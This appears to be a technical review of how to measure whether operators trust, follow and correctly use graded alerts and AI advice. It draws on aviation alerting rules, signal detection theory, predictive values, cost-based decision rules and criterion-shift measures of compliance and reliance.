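# Measuring whether people trust, follow and correctly use graded advice from AI systems

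## What graduated advisory modes are and what correct use means

A graduated advisory mode signals one of several grades of certainty or urgency, whereas a plain alarm either sounds or stays silent. Aircraft have long used such modes, and AI decision aids now do something similar when they attach a confidence level to an answer or decline to answer. Evaluating a graduated mode means finding out whether the operator, who receives the advice and makes the decision, responds correctly to each grade.

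The US Federal Aviation Administration rule *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), whose wording took effect in January 2011, defines three grades of cockpit alert for transport aeroplanes. A *warning* requires the crew's immediate awareness and immediate response, a *caution* requires immediate awareness and a later response, and an *advisory* requires awareness and may require a later response. Warnings are red, cautions are amber or yellow, and advisories can be any colour except red or green. On the display described in Garmin's *System Alert Messages*, a triple chime accompanies a warning and a single chime accompanies a caution.

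Suppose an amber caution reports low oil pressure. Going by the rule, a pilot uses the caution correctly by reading the message immediately, finishing anything more urgent, and then dealing with the oil pressure. Shutting the engine down the moment the light comes on would treat the caution as a warning, and leaving the message unread until after landing would treat it as an advisory. The FAA's guidance on the rule, *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), leaves the action itself to checklists, training and basic airmanship.

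Now suppose the sensor had failed and the oil pressure was fine all along. The pilot who worked through the checklist still did the right thing given what the panel showed, although the action turned out to be unnecessary. An evaluator can judge the response against the grade or against the true state of the aircraft, and the two judgments differ whenever the system errs. Either standard is defensible, but evaluators have to state which one they use, because a pilot can score perfectly on one and poorly on the other.

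### What a grade can express

The FAA defines its three grades by urgency, without reference to how probable the fault is. A minor fault can be quite certain and still merit only an advisory, while a ground-proximity warning calls for an immediate response even though some of these warnings are false.

Other systems grade likelihood. An AI classifier that reads X-rays might label one image "abnormal, 95% confident" and another "abnormal, 60% confident". The percentage is how often labels with that confidence should prove right, not a measure of how soon the patient needs treatment. People seem to respond to such grades, at least roughly. In *Facilitating Appropriate Reliance on AI*, a talk reviewing research on human-computer interaction, Liao cites a 2020 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which participants followed an AI more readily when it displayed high certainty. The benefit was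 limited when the AI and the people were unsure about the same cases, which Liao notes is common.

A grade can also express authority, meaning how far the designers let the system go towards making the decision. A terrain-alerting system can inform the crew that the ground is close. It can also recommend or command an action, such as the spoken "pull up" that the FAA's guidance gives as an example. A more assertive design would start the climb by itself unless the pilot cancelled it. Doing nothing would then mean accepting the advice, whereas doing nothing after a spoken "pull up" means disregarding it. An evaluator who counted button presses as agreement would wrongly record a pilot who let the automatic climb continue as having rejected the advice.

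Real systems mix these scales. Some cockpit cautions flag conditions that can develop into a time-critical warning, so amber means both "less urgent" and "not yet certain". The FAA also recognises in its guidance that the same condition may need a higher grade in one phase of flight than in another. Mixing the scales is not a fault in itself, but it can cause errors unrelated to attention or trust. An operator who takes amber to mean "act soon" when the designer meant "perhaps" can see every signal clearly and still respond incorrectly.

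The vocabulary also varies. In aviation, "warning" names the top grade, though according to FAA guidance many older rules use "warning" and "alert" generically. In laboratory experiments on graded alarms, "warning" often names the middle grade and "alarm" the top one. From here on, whatever terms the original study used, a *stage* is one grade of a graduated system. *Alarm* means the top stage, where the system is most certain that action is needed, and *caution* means a middle stage, where the system flags a possible problem with less certainty.

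### Trust, compliance and two meanings of reliance

In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) define *trust* as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve a goal under uncertainty and vulnerability. In their model, beliefs about the system shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the person acts on that intention if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent this. An operator may trust an aid but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

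Researchers disagree about how to define trust. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisors, follows an older tradition in which trust involves a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. Lee and See object to defining trust as an intention or a behaviour because workload and self-confidence also affect what people do, and such a definition attributes their effects to trust. The evidence favours separating trust from behaviour. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (Drnec, Marathe and colleagues, 2016) reviews cases in which operators reported high trust but chose manual control, and others in which overloaded operators used poor automation that they said they did not trust. A trust questionnaire therefore cannot replace observing what people do.

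Alarm research uses two terms for behaviour that Joachim Meyer suggested in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) and developed in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). *Compliance* is doing what an alert calls for, and *reliance*, in this tradition, is refraining from action because no alert has come. The two are worth measuring separately because different errors ought to damage them. False alarms give operators a reason to stop complying, and missed events give them a reason to stop relying on the absence of an alert.

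Research on AI advice uses "reliance" differently from alarm research, to mean adopting the system's output. Liao stresses that reliance in this sense, unlike trust, is an observable action. When a pilot acts on a red light, an alarm researcher records compliance and an AI researcher records reliance. When the panel stays dark and the pilot carries on, the alarm researcher records reliance, and the AI researcher may record nothing because the system gave no output to adopt.

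From here on, *reliance on silence* means reliance in the alarm researchers' sense, and *reliance* alone means adopting an AI system's advice. The two overlap a little in practice. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* reports a 2012 experiment by Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler in which a green cue meant "no threat", and it counts acting on that cue as reliance in the alarm sense. The explicit all-clear plays the same part there as silence, though an AI researcher would call it advice.

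### Misuse, disuse and the two ways to be wrong

In a 1997 human-factors review, Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance on automation *misuse*, and neglecting or underusing it *disuse*. They wrote that misuse leads to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse, they found, commonly results from false alarms, which often occur because designers set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the dangerous condition is.

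As an example of misuse, Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and then ran aground. As an example of disuse, they cite paper-mill operators who undermined the potential benefits of automated controllers by rejecting them.

They argue that trust should match what the system can do. Trust that exceeds capability (overtrust) tends to lead to misuse, and trust that falls short of it (distrust) tends to lead to disuse. Two other properties of trust matter a good deal for graded advice. *Resolution* is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. *Specificity* is whether trust attaches to particular functions and modes or to the system as a whole. An operator who trusts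 the alarm and the caution equally may have about the right level of trust on average but still follow too many cautions and too few alarms.

AI-advice research sorts individual decisions into a two-by-two table, which Liao presents in this form:

| | Operator follows the advice | Operator does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate non-reliance |

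Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, equate the older terms misuse and disuse with over-reliance and under-reliance. Like Liao, they treat over-reliance as something a person does. They also include cases where a person delegates a decision to a system but should not have, which the table does not capture.

Over-reliance gets most of the attention, but it is not always the commoner error. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams that answered questions with AI help, the teams missed 3.9% of the opportunities for the AI to help them, and the AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had been right at first. (The two percentages have different denominators, so they compare rates of error and not numbers of errors.)

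How often an error occurs is also a poor guide to how much harm it does. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) argues that over-reliance is the worse failure for the community health workers it studied. A worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on her training, supervisors and peers, while one who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. That seems right there, but the argument depends on having a decent fallback. An aircraft crew that disregards a true ground-proximity warning has no supervisor to consult and very little time, so under-reliance is the fatal error in that setting.

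The table is limited for graded advice because it treats each piece of advice as plainly right or wrong. A caution meaning "there is perhaps a 30% chance of a fault" is not wrong whenever no fault exists; if the grade is accurate, there should be no fault about seven times in ten. Evaluators can judge such a stage only over many cases, by its positive predictive value (the share of its alerts that are true). The table also treats following advice as a yes-or-no matter. Liao points out that people who use large language models adopt part of an answer, edit it or just take an idea from it, and that for something like a cover letter, the applicant and the employer may disagree about what a good output is.

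An operator who follows everything a highly accurate system outputs will land mostly in the top-left cell without exercising any judgement. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) argue that this operator is merely complying. They prefer a definition under which appropriate reliance requires telling good advice from bad and acting on the difference. Their stricter standard is more useful for an evaluation because correct decisions made by habit give no reason to expect a correct decision when the system errs.

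### Why the evaluation is socio-technical

An evaluation is *socio-technical* when it tests the person, the display, the task and the organisation together. A simple model of the operator's choice, which Liao takes from earlier work, makes the reason fairly exact. Let P<sub>m</sub> be the operator's estimate of the probability that the AI model is right, and P<sub>h</sub> the operator's estimate of being right unaided. Let R be the reward for a correct decision and L the loss from a wrong one. The expected utilities are:

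EU(rely) = P<sub>m</sub>R − (1 − P<sub>m</sub>)L

EU(not rely) = P<sub>h</sub>R − (1 − P<sub>h</sub>)L

Subtracting the second line from the first gives (P<sub>m</sub> − P<sub>h</sub>)(R + L). The operator should therefore rely on the model whenever they think it is more likely to be right than they are. Both probabilities are the operator's estimates. The display can change P<sub>m</sub>, and experience and self-confidence change P<sub>h</sub>. A test of the model alone measures its true accuracy, which affects the decision only through the operator's estimate, P<sub>m</sub>.

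As long as R and L are the same for both choices, raising them widens the gap between the options but cannot reverse the preference. The preference can reverse if an organisation punishes an operator more for being wrong after overriding the system's advice than after following it. Overriding then carries a larger L, and a rational operator may follow advice that looks worse than their own judgement. Parasuraman and Riley used the term *abuse* for a related failure, in which designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance. They held that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

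A system's own accuracy is not enough to predict joint performance, the accuracy of operator and system together. Wiczorek and colleagues asked 60 students to spot the digit 3 in blurred images, with red or green cues to help in some blocks of trials. They measured performance as sensitivity (d′), which is zero for someone who cannot tell targets from non-targets and rises as the two become easier to separate. The better cues would have achieved a d′ of 3.03 alone, but students who had both the image and the cue reached 2.05 in their first aided block and 2.39 in their second. The weaker cues would have achieved 1.93 alone, and students using them reached 1.64 and 1.46. The students did worse than the cues alone because they gave them too little weight. This was a laboratory task with yes-or-no cues, and the students had no expertise that the aid lacked, so it does not show that people generally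 make a system's results worse.

Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, compared collision-warning systems that were equally accurate but gave different kinds of needless alarms. They put 64 drivers in a simulator, some with a system that was right in only 5 of its 17 alarms (29%). For one group, the needless alarms came at random, while for another they came at moments that looked potentially hazardous, such as when a vehicle was parking, so the driver could see what had set them off. Random alarms reduced trust and compliance, whereas understandable ones fostered both in later events, a difference that a test of accuracy alone would have missed. The drivers were 20 to 35 years old and met needless alarms far more often than they would on a real road, so the size of the effect may differ for other drivers or in ordinary driving.

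The FAA's approval guidance calls for evaluating the alerting function as a whole in a representative flight deck, with pilots of varied background and expertise. Studies of AI advice mostly fall short of this standard. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments used novices, typically laypeople or crowd workers, and that 7 used a simulated AI in place of a real one. Such studies can show how people in general react to a confidence label, but they are weak grounds for predicting what a radiologist or a control-room operator will do with one at work.

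## Thresholds, base rates and the correct response to each stage

To score an operator's response to a caution, an evaluator has to know the right response, which depends on how likely the caution is to be true and how serious each kind of mistake would be. Evaluators can calculate the likelihood using signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how detectors perform on noisy evidence.

### One threshold

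In a hypothetical chemical plant, a sensor checks every container of the finished product. Some containers are faulty because the product's molecular weight is too high. On a graph, the readings from good and faulty containers form two overlapping bell curves, with a higher average for the faulty containers. A reading in the overlap could come from either kind of container, so no rule based on the reading alone can sort them all correctly.

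Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The simplest version of the theory assumes that both curves are equally wide. A larger d′ means the curves overlap less.

The designer still has to choose a *threshold*, the reading above which the alarm sounds. Each container then produces one of four outcomes. If the container is faulty, an alarm is a *hit* and silence is a *miss*. If it is good, an alarm is a *false alarm* and silence is a *correct rejection*. With a d′ of 1.7, a threshold halfway between the peaks would catch about 80% of the faulty containers and wrongly flag about 20% of the good ones. A lower threshold would catch more of the faulty containers but also flag more of the good ones.

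Moving the threshold leaves d′ unchanged. An evaluator can recover d′ from the two rates with the formula

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a distance in standard deviations on the bell curve. A jumpy detector and a reluctant one can therefore turn out to be equally good at telling faulty containers from good ones. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, point out that the same measures apply to a person, a machine or the two working together, which makes them a common yardstick for joint performance. They also point out that the standard theory sorts every case into signal or noise, with nothing in between. That is awkward for a container whose molecular weight is a hair over the limit, and their "fuzzy" version lets a case count as a signal to some degree. The arithmetic below keeps to the standard version.

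Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, say that designers usually set the threshold low because they assume a miss is worse than a false alarm. A low threshold produces many false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe cite earlier work by Sorkin and Woods showing that a person and machine together may outperform the person alone only when the false-alarm rate is fairly low.

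### Two thresholds, then three

In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed a "likelihood alarm display", in which the monitoring system computes how likely an event is and encodes that likelihood in the alert. They tried two codes, the colour of a visual alarm and the wording of a synthetic voice.

On the two curves, such a system has a second threshold above the first. A reading above both thresholds produces an alarm, a reading between them produces a caution, and a reading below both produces silence. The sensor is no more accurate, but the operator gets more of the information it collects. A plain alarm gives the same signal for a reading just over the threshold as for one far beyond it.

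Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, built a system of this kind for a simulated chemical plant, with red for an alarm, amber for a caution and green in place of silence. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk reused its settings in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*. Out of every 100 containers, 30 are faulty, and the system issues 16 alarms and 52 cautions. The published positive predictive values (PPVs) are .88 for alarms and .29 for cautions, so about 14 of the alarms and 15 of the cautions are for faulty containers. The remaining faulty container must be among the 32 shown as green.

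| Stage | Containers per 100 | Faulty | Good | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 16 | 14 | 2 | .88 |
| Caution | 52 | 15 | 37 | .29 |
| Silence | 32 | 1 | 31 | .03 |

As a check, these counts imply a d′ of about 1.7 at the lower threshold and 1.8 at the upper one. The two values should be equal, but they differ because the counts are rounded to whole containers.

The PPV is 14/16 for the alarm and 15/52 for the caution. For silence, the *negative predictive value*, the share of silences that are correct, is 31/32, or .97. A plain alarm with only the lower threshold would sound 68 times and be right 29 times, a PPV of .43.

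In this system, a container has a 30% chance of being faulty before any signal appears and a 29% chance after an amber caution, so an operator who knows the base rate learns almost nothing from the caution. The other two stages provide nearly all the information, because an alarm raises the chance to 88% and silence lowers it to 3%. Calling the middle stage a "warning" may well lead operators to think a fault is likely, when it actually means that the sensor reading was inconclusive.

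Wiczorek and colleagues also tested a version with a third threshold, which splits the 52 cautions into 18 stronger ones with a PPV of .5 and 34 weaker ones with a PPV of .18. About 9 of the stronger cautions and 6 of the weaker ones are true. Whether the split is useful depends on how serious each kind of error is.

### What happens when the event is rare

A fault rate of 30% would be catastrophic for most factories, and the events that safety alarms guard against are far rarer. Experimenters use high base rates so that participants see enough faults in a session of practical length. The simulated plant of Wiczorek and colleagues checks about six containers a minute, so at a base rate of 1% a participant would need more than eight hours to see 30 faulty ones.

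Suppose the same system moves to a plant where 1% of containers are faulty. The sensor and thresholds don't change, so the system still issues an alarm for 14 in 30 faulty containers (47%) and 2 in 70 good ones (2.9%). Out of 10,000 containers, 100 are now faulty and 9,900 are good. The system issues about 47 true alarms and 283 false ones, so the alarm's PPV falls from .88 to .14. It also issues about 50 true cautions and 5,233 false ones, so the caution's PPV is just under .01.

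Bayes' rule gives the same result in a form that is easier to apply to other cases. The odds that a container is faulty after the alarm sounds equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio of the alarm's hit rate to its false-alarm rate. That ratio is about 16 in both plants, but the odds beforehand are 3 to 7 in the first plant and 1 to 99 in the second.

Cazares (2017), in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, describes a similar case, an imaginary air-cargo scanner that detects 90% of threats and falsely flags 5% of harmless items. With 100 threats among 10,100 items, only 15% of its alarms are true. She calls the detection and false-alarm rates the developer's view and the predictive values the operator's view. A scanner can pass its acceptance test on the developer's numbers and still exasperate its operators. To illustrate the consequences, she cites a newspaper report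 on a warship off Bahrain in 1987. Someone had switched off the audible alarm because its frequent beeps bothered him, and the radar operator was looking away when the display flashed a sign of an incoming jet, whose attack killed 37 sailors.

A stricter threshold does not help much. With a d′ of 1.7 and a base rate of 1%, a threshold strict enough to make half of all alarms correct would leave about 93% of faulty containers undetected. *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) explains that PPV is often low, even for very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds, because danger is rare.

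An operator trained in the first plant learns that seven alarms in eight are true, but in the second plant six in seven are false. If the operator still acts on every alarm there, they will take about 283 needless actions for every 47 useful ones. Retraining them to "trust the alarm" would not help, because the system's discrimination has not changed and their belief about how often alarms are true is out of date. Silence is safer in the second plant, where a fault is present during about one silence in 1,300, compared with one in 32 in the first.

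The base rate alone can greatly change predictive values. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) varied only the frequency of faults and produced alarms with PPVs from .1 to .9, while the negative predictive value fell from .98 to .41. An evaluation that reports compliance without the base rate therefore leaves out a large part of what the operator was responding to. Calculating predictive values for a new site assumes that hit and false-alarm rates carry over, which they may not if the good containers there differ from those in the test.

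### The cost rule

Suppose the operator can only act or not act, and cannot investigate further. Let p be the probability that the event is real, given the displayed stage. For an alarm or a caution, p is its PPV. Let C<sub>FA</sub> be the loss from a needless action and C<sub>miss</sub> the loss from failing to act on a real event, both measured against the correct decision.

Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)C<sub>FA</sub>. Not acting is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is pC<sub>miss</sub>. Acting is the better choice when

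pC<sub>miss</sub> > (1 − p)C<sub>FA</sub>

which rearranges to

p > C<sub>FA</sub> / (C<sub>FA</sub> + C<sub>miss</sub>)

If the two errors cost the same, the right-hand side is .5. In the original plant, the operator should then act only on alarms (.88). This policy produces 18 errors per 100 containers: 2 needless repairs, 15 faults missed after cautions and 1 missed after silence. Acting on cautions as well would produce 40 errors, and never acting would produce 30.

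A perfectly rational operator would still make those 18 errors with this system, so an evaluator who scores responses against the true state of each container should compare an operator's error count with 18 rather than zero.

If a miss instead costs ten times as much as a needless repair, the right-hand side drops to 1/11, or about .09, and cautions, at .29, are well above it. With a needless repair counted as one unit, acting on alarms alone costs 162 units per 100 containers, while acting on cautions as well costs 49. Silence, at .03, is still below the threshold, so the correct response to it is still no action.

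In practice, nobody knows exactly how bad a missed fault is, but it is enough to know roughly how many times worse it is than a needless action. At each stage, acting is worthwhile if that ratio is above the break-even point, which is the number of good containers at that stage divided by the number of faulty ones.

| Stage | Share faulty, 30% base rate | Act if a miss costs more than | Share faulty, 1% base rate | Act if a miss costs more than |
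|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | .88 | 0.14 times a needless action | .14 | 6 times |
| Caution | .29 | 2.5 times | .009 | 105 times |
| Silence | .03 | 31 times | .0008 | about 1,300 times |

At the 30% base rate, operators should act on cautions and do nothing when the system is silent if a miss is judged to be anywhere from 2.5 to 31 times as bad as a needless action. At 1%, with a miss still ten times as bad, they should act on alarms and ignore cautions. If the two errors are equally bad at that base rate, they should ignore alarms too.

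A compliance rate alone therefore can't show how trusting or diligent people are. Participants using the original system acted on 31% of its cautions. The experiment deducted two points for either error, which made the right figure 0%, so they complied too much. If the penalty for a miss had been ten times that for an unnecessary action, the right figure would have been 100%, and the same 31% would have been too little. If a hospital or control room reports that "operators acted on 31% of cautions" without saying how serious each kind of error is, readers can't judge whether that figure is high or low.

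The rule also implies that, as long as PPV and costs stay the same, the operator should act on every alert within a stage or on none. Alarm researchers call this *extreme responding*. Many people instead do what Manzey and colleagues describe as *probability matching*: if about 80% of alarms are true, they follow about 80% of them. This wastes information because the operator can't tell which alarms to skip. In the original plant, an operator who acted on a random 29% of the 52 cautions would make about 21 errors on those containers, against 15 for one who ignored them all.

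People sometimes follow the rule more closely. Getty and colleagues paid participants bonuses for doing well on a tracking task and for responding quickly to warnings. Participants responded quickly when PPV was high and mostly slowly when it was low, and the researchers judged these strategies essentially optimal for the payoffs. A slow response to an unreliable alarm can be a sensible use of attention, even though incident investigators might well call it complacency.

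### When an extra grade is worth having

Finer grades help a rational operator only if they change what the operator should do. When misses and needless actions count equally, the third threshold in the chemical plant does not lower the best possible total of 18 errors. The stronger cautions have a PPV of exactly .5, so acting on them and ignoring them are equally good. If a miss counts three times as much as a needless action, the operator should act on the stronger cautions (PPV .5) and ignore the weaker ones (PPV .18). The weighted error total is then 32 per 100 containers. With only one kind of caution, the best policy is to act on all of them, which gives a weighted total of 42.

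A single well-placed threshold is enough, without grades, when the only options are to act or not and when the base rate and how serious misses and false alarms are never change. With a d′ of 1.7, equally serious errors and a 30% base rate, the best plain alarm would lead to about 17 errors per 100 containers, slightly fewer than the graded system's 18. Wiczorek and colleagues raise the possibility that a plain alarm with a stricter threshold would have done as well in their own study, because participants may have treated the weaker cautions as all-clears and the stronger ones as alarms.

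One argument for graded advice is that conditions vary. A designer who sets a single threshold applies the same judgement about how much each kind of error matters to every plant, shift and emergency. A graded system lets the operator act on cautions when a miss would be disastrous and ignore them when it would not. The other argument is that grades can help operators decide what to check.

### Checking as a third option

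Often the operator can look at the underlying data before deciding. Manzey and colleagues describe this as a decision in two steps. The operator follows the alert outright if it seems likely enough to be true, and ignores it outright if it seems unlikely enough. Otherwise they check the data and then decide. Checking takes time away from other work.

Let K be the cost of one check, and suppose for now that a check always reveals the truth. The most a check can save is the expected cost of the best unchecked choice, so checking is worthwhile when

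K < the smaller of pC<sub>miss</sub> and (1 − p)C<sub>FA</sub>

Suppose the two kinds of error in the original plant are equally bad, and each counts as one unit of loss. Checking a caution prevents .29 units of loss on average, compared with .125 for an alarm and .03 for a silence. If each check counts as .2 units, the operator should act on alarms at once, check every caution and leave silences alone. The total loss is then 13.4 units per 100 containers, down from 18 with no checks.

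When a miss and a needless repair cost the same, a check is worth most at p = .5, where the operator is least certain, so Manzey and colleagues expected people to check most often there. When the costs differ, a check is worth most at the value of p where acting and not acting are equally good. If a miss costs ten times as much as a needless repair, a check is worth .71 units after a caution and .31 after a silence, but still only .125 after an alarm, so the operator has more reason to check after a silence than after an alarm.

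The correct response also depends on the base rate. At a base rate of 1%, with a miss still ten times as bad as a false alarm, checking a red alarm is worth .86 units and checking an amber caution only about .09. If a check still uses up .2 units, an operator trained to check cautions and obey alarms would need to check the alarms and ignore the cautions instead.

In practice, checks also produce errors. Cazares adds a second, more expensive scanner to her cargo example and sends it only the 590 items that the first one flagged. It raises 108 alarms, of which 88 are true, so the PPV rises from .15 to .81. Part of this gain comes from the first scanner, which had already raised the share of threats from 1% of items to 15%. The second scanner also clears 2 real threats, which brings the total missed from 10 to 12. These figures hold only if the second scanner performs as well as assumed on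 items that the first one wrongly flagged. For example, a pilot who checks an oil-pressure caution by reading a gauge fed by the same broken sensor learns nothing about whether the caution is correct.

In principle, grading should help more as the cost of each check rises. In the chemical plant, at .2 units per check, the best response to a plain alarm is to check all 68 alerts. This costs 14.6 units in total, and the graded system costs 13.4, a saving of only 1.2. At .4 units per check, the plain alarm costs 28.2 units and the graded system 18, a saving of 10.2. *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information* (Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey) nonetheless found no benefit of graded over plain alarms when checking was made more costly. The predicted saving is small over much of the range, so an experiment could easily miss it, or people may not ration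 their checks as the formula recommends.

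## Measuring compliance, checking and reliance on silence

Once evaluators have worked out the right response to each stage, they need to record what operators do. Researchers mostly use four measures: how often operators respond, how fast they respond, how often they check the underlying data first, and how much the system's output shifts their judgement.

### Response rate

The response rate for a stage is the number of times operators acted on it divided by the number of times the system issued it. For silence, evaluators measure the share of silent cases in which the operator did nothing. They can calculate both using only a log of what the system displayed and what the operator did.

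An operator who acts on an alarm may have obeyed it, or may have looked at the data and agreed with it. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, calls a response *blind* if the operator did not check first:

blind compliance = P(act without checking | alert)

blind reliance on silence = P(do nothing without checking | silence)

Schuler uses *agreement* for a response rate measured regardless of whether the operator checked. Suppose the raw data are shown next to the alarm and the operator reads them correctly every time. The operator then acts on exactly the true alarms, so agreement equals the alarm's PPV even if the operator ignores the alarm. In Schuler's meta-analysis of 22 studies, agreement with alarms averaged 74% and blind compliance 44%. The agreement figure comes from only three studies, so the size of the gap is very uncertain.

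### Response time

Response time, measured from the start of an alert to the operator's action, can reveal checks that a response rate does not. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), a technical report that became a journal article in 2007, describes an experiment in which 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred. They also had to press a key whenever a deliberately hard-to-read gauge left its safe range, which happened on 40 of the 80 trials. One group worked unaided and another had a perfect aid. A "false-alarm group" had an aid that caught every failure but also sounded on 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. A "miss group" had an aid that never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

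The false-alarm group responded to 93% of true alarms, nearly as many as the perfect-aid group (96%). However, they took 1.69 seconds to respond, compared with 0.41 seconds for the perfect-aid group. They were slower even than the unaided students, who had to notice the failure themselves and took 0.91 seconds. Dixon and colleagues infer that the false-alarm group was double-checking the gauge before pressing the key.

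A slow response can also mean that the operator was busy with something else. An ignored alert has no response time, so the average response time leaves out the alerts that operators distrusted most. Evaluators should therefore also report the share of alerts that went unanswered.

### Checking rate

The checking rate for a stage is the share of its outputs after which the operator looks at the underlying data before deciding. To record it, researchers usually put the data behind a button or on a separate screen. In the simulated chemical plant of Manzey and colleagues, participants opened a menu, picked a container and waited two seconds for an image of its heat distribution, which took about eight seconds in total. A real operator might only need to glance at a gauge, so a rate measured this way may understate checking in a real workplace. A click also shows only that the operator opened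 the data, not that they read it properly.

Eye tracking can record glances without hiding anything. *Operators’ Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2012) used it in a flight simulation with alarms that were between 68.75% and 93.75% reliable. Every group with alarms did better on the task the alarms supported than a group without them. But the group with the least reliable alarms needed more attentional effort to get that benefit, and its relative performance declined on a task that had no alarm. Scores on the supported task alone would not have shown either effect.

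Recording operators' checks matters even more when measuring reliance on silence, because an operator who does nothing may be relying on the silence or watching the gauges. Researchers who cannot log glances can look for worse performance on another task. Dixon and colleagues measured how far the target drifted in a tracking task before any alert sounded, reasoning that students who were watching the gauge would track less accurately.

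### Criterion shift

Some people call a great many things faulty, with or without an aid, and a response rate would count this habit as compliance. In a 2009 study of physicians' responses to clinical reminders, Vashitz and colleagues pointed out that researchers should ideally measure compliance against what people do without cues. Wiczorek and colleagues did this in their 2012 blurred-digit experiment, comparing each participant's aided work with their own unaided work. The comparison uses the *criterion*, c, which is the operator's own threshold for calling something a fault:

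c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A criterion of zero is neutral. A negative value means that the operator is quick to report a fault, and a positive value means that they are reluctant. The evaluator calculates c from the unaided trials, from the trials with an alert and from the trials with silence or an all-clear, and then takes two differences:

compliance = c<sub>unaided</sub> − c<sub>alert</sub>

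reliance on silence = c<sub>silence</sub> − c<sub>unaided</sub>

Suppose an inspector working alone reports 80% of faulty containers and 20% of good ones, which gives a c of 0. After an alert, the inspector reports 97% of faulty containers and 56% of good ones, so c falls to −1.0 and compliance is 1.0. After silence, the inspector reports 63% and 9%, so c rises to 0.5 and reliance on silence is 0.5. If the system's output made no difference, both scores would be zero. For a graded system, the evaluator separately calculates the shift in c after a caution.

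Signal detection theory also gives the right size for the shift. If p is the probability of a fault before the operator looks at the container, and d′ is the operator's own sensitivity, the criterion with the lowest expected cost is

c = (1/d′) ln[(1 − p)C<sub>FA</sub> / (pC<sub>miss</sub>)]

In unaided work p is the base rate, and after an alert it is the PPV. Subtracting one criterion from the other cancels the costs and the base rate, leaving

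best compliance = (1/d′) ln(alert's hit rate / alert's false-alarm rate)

Unlike the right response rate, this benchmark does not depend on base rates or on how serious each kind of error is. It assumes that the operator's errors and the system's errors are unrelated. For the caution in the chemical plant, the two rates are nearly equal, so the best shift is about zero. An inspector who can see the data and becomes readier to report a fault after that caution is therefore over-complying. This is true even if misses are very serious, because an inspector who fears misses should already have a low criterion when working alone.

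*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) applied the measure to 80 students who judged from the length of bars whether products were faulty, as half of them were. The students' d′ was about 1.8 without help, and each then worked with either a better aid (d′ 2.6, PPV .9) or a weaker one (d′ 1.05, PPV .7). During the main trials, half the students learned after each decision whether they had been right. The benchmarks below come from the formula, and the other figures are the students' average shifts.

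| Aid and measure | Benchmark | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better aid, compliance | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Better aid, reliance on silence | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Weaker aid, compliance | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Weaker aid, reliance on silence | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Without feedback, the students gave the better aid too little weight. With the weaker aid, most of the shifts look about right, but joint d′ was 1.6, lower than when the students worked alone. Wiczorek and Meyer conclude that the students should have ignored the weaker aid.

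The students may sometimes have obeyed the weaker aid without really looking at the bar. Someone who did this on 30% of trials and judged the rest from the bar alone would have a criterion shift of about 0.5 and a joint d′ of about 1.55. Someone who weighed the cue and the bar together on every trial would have the same shift but a joint d′ of about 2.0, provided the two sources of error were unrelated. Evaluators cannot distinguish these two people by the criterion shift alone, so they need to report joint performance with it.

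The measure also needs a lot of data. The evaluator must know the truth about every case and have an unaided baseline, which few workplaces can provide. There must also be enough false alerts to estimate a false-alarm rate. The better aid showed about 100 red cues in 200 trials, and only about 10 were false, so each student's false-alarm rate after a red cue depends on about ten decisions. A rate of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite z, so researchers have to adjust it, for example by assuming half an error.

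### The dispute over independence

*Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* led Meyer to separate compliance from reliance on silence. In its simulated production task, students adjusted only partly to how valid the warnings were and kept responding to invalid ones until the end. In Meyer's later analysis, the best response to an alert depends only on its PPV, and the best response to silence depends only on its negative predictive value (NPV). A rational operator would therefore not let false alarms affect how they treat silence. Researchers disagree about whether real operators keep compliance and reliance on silence separate.

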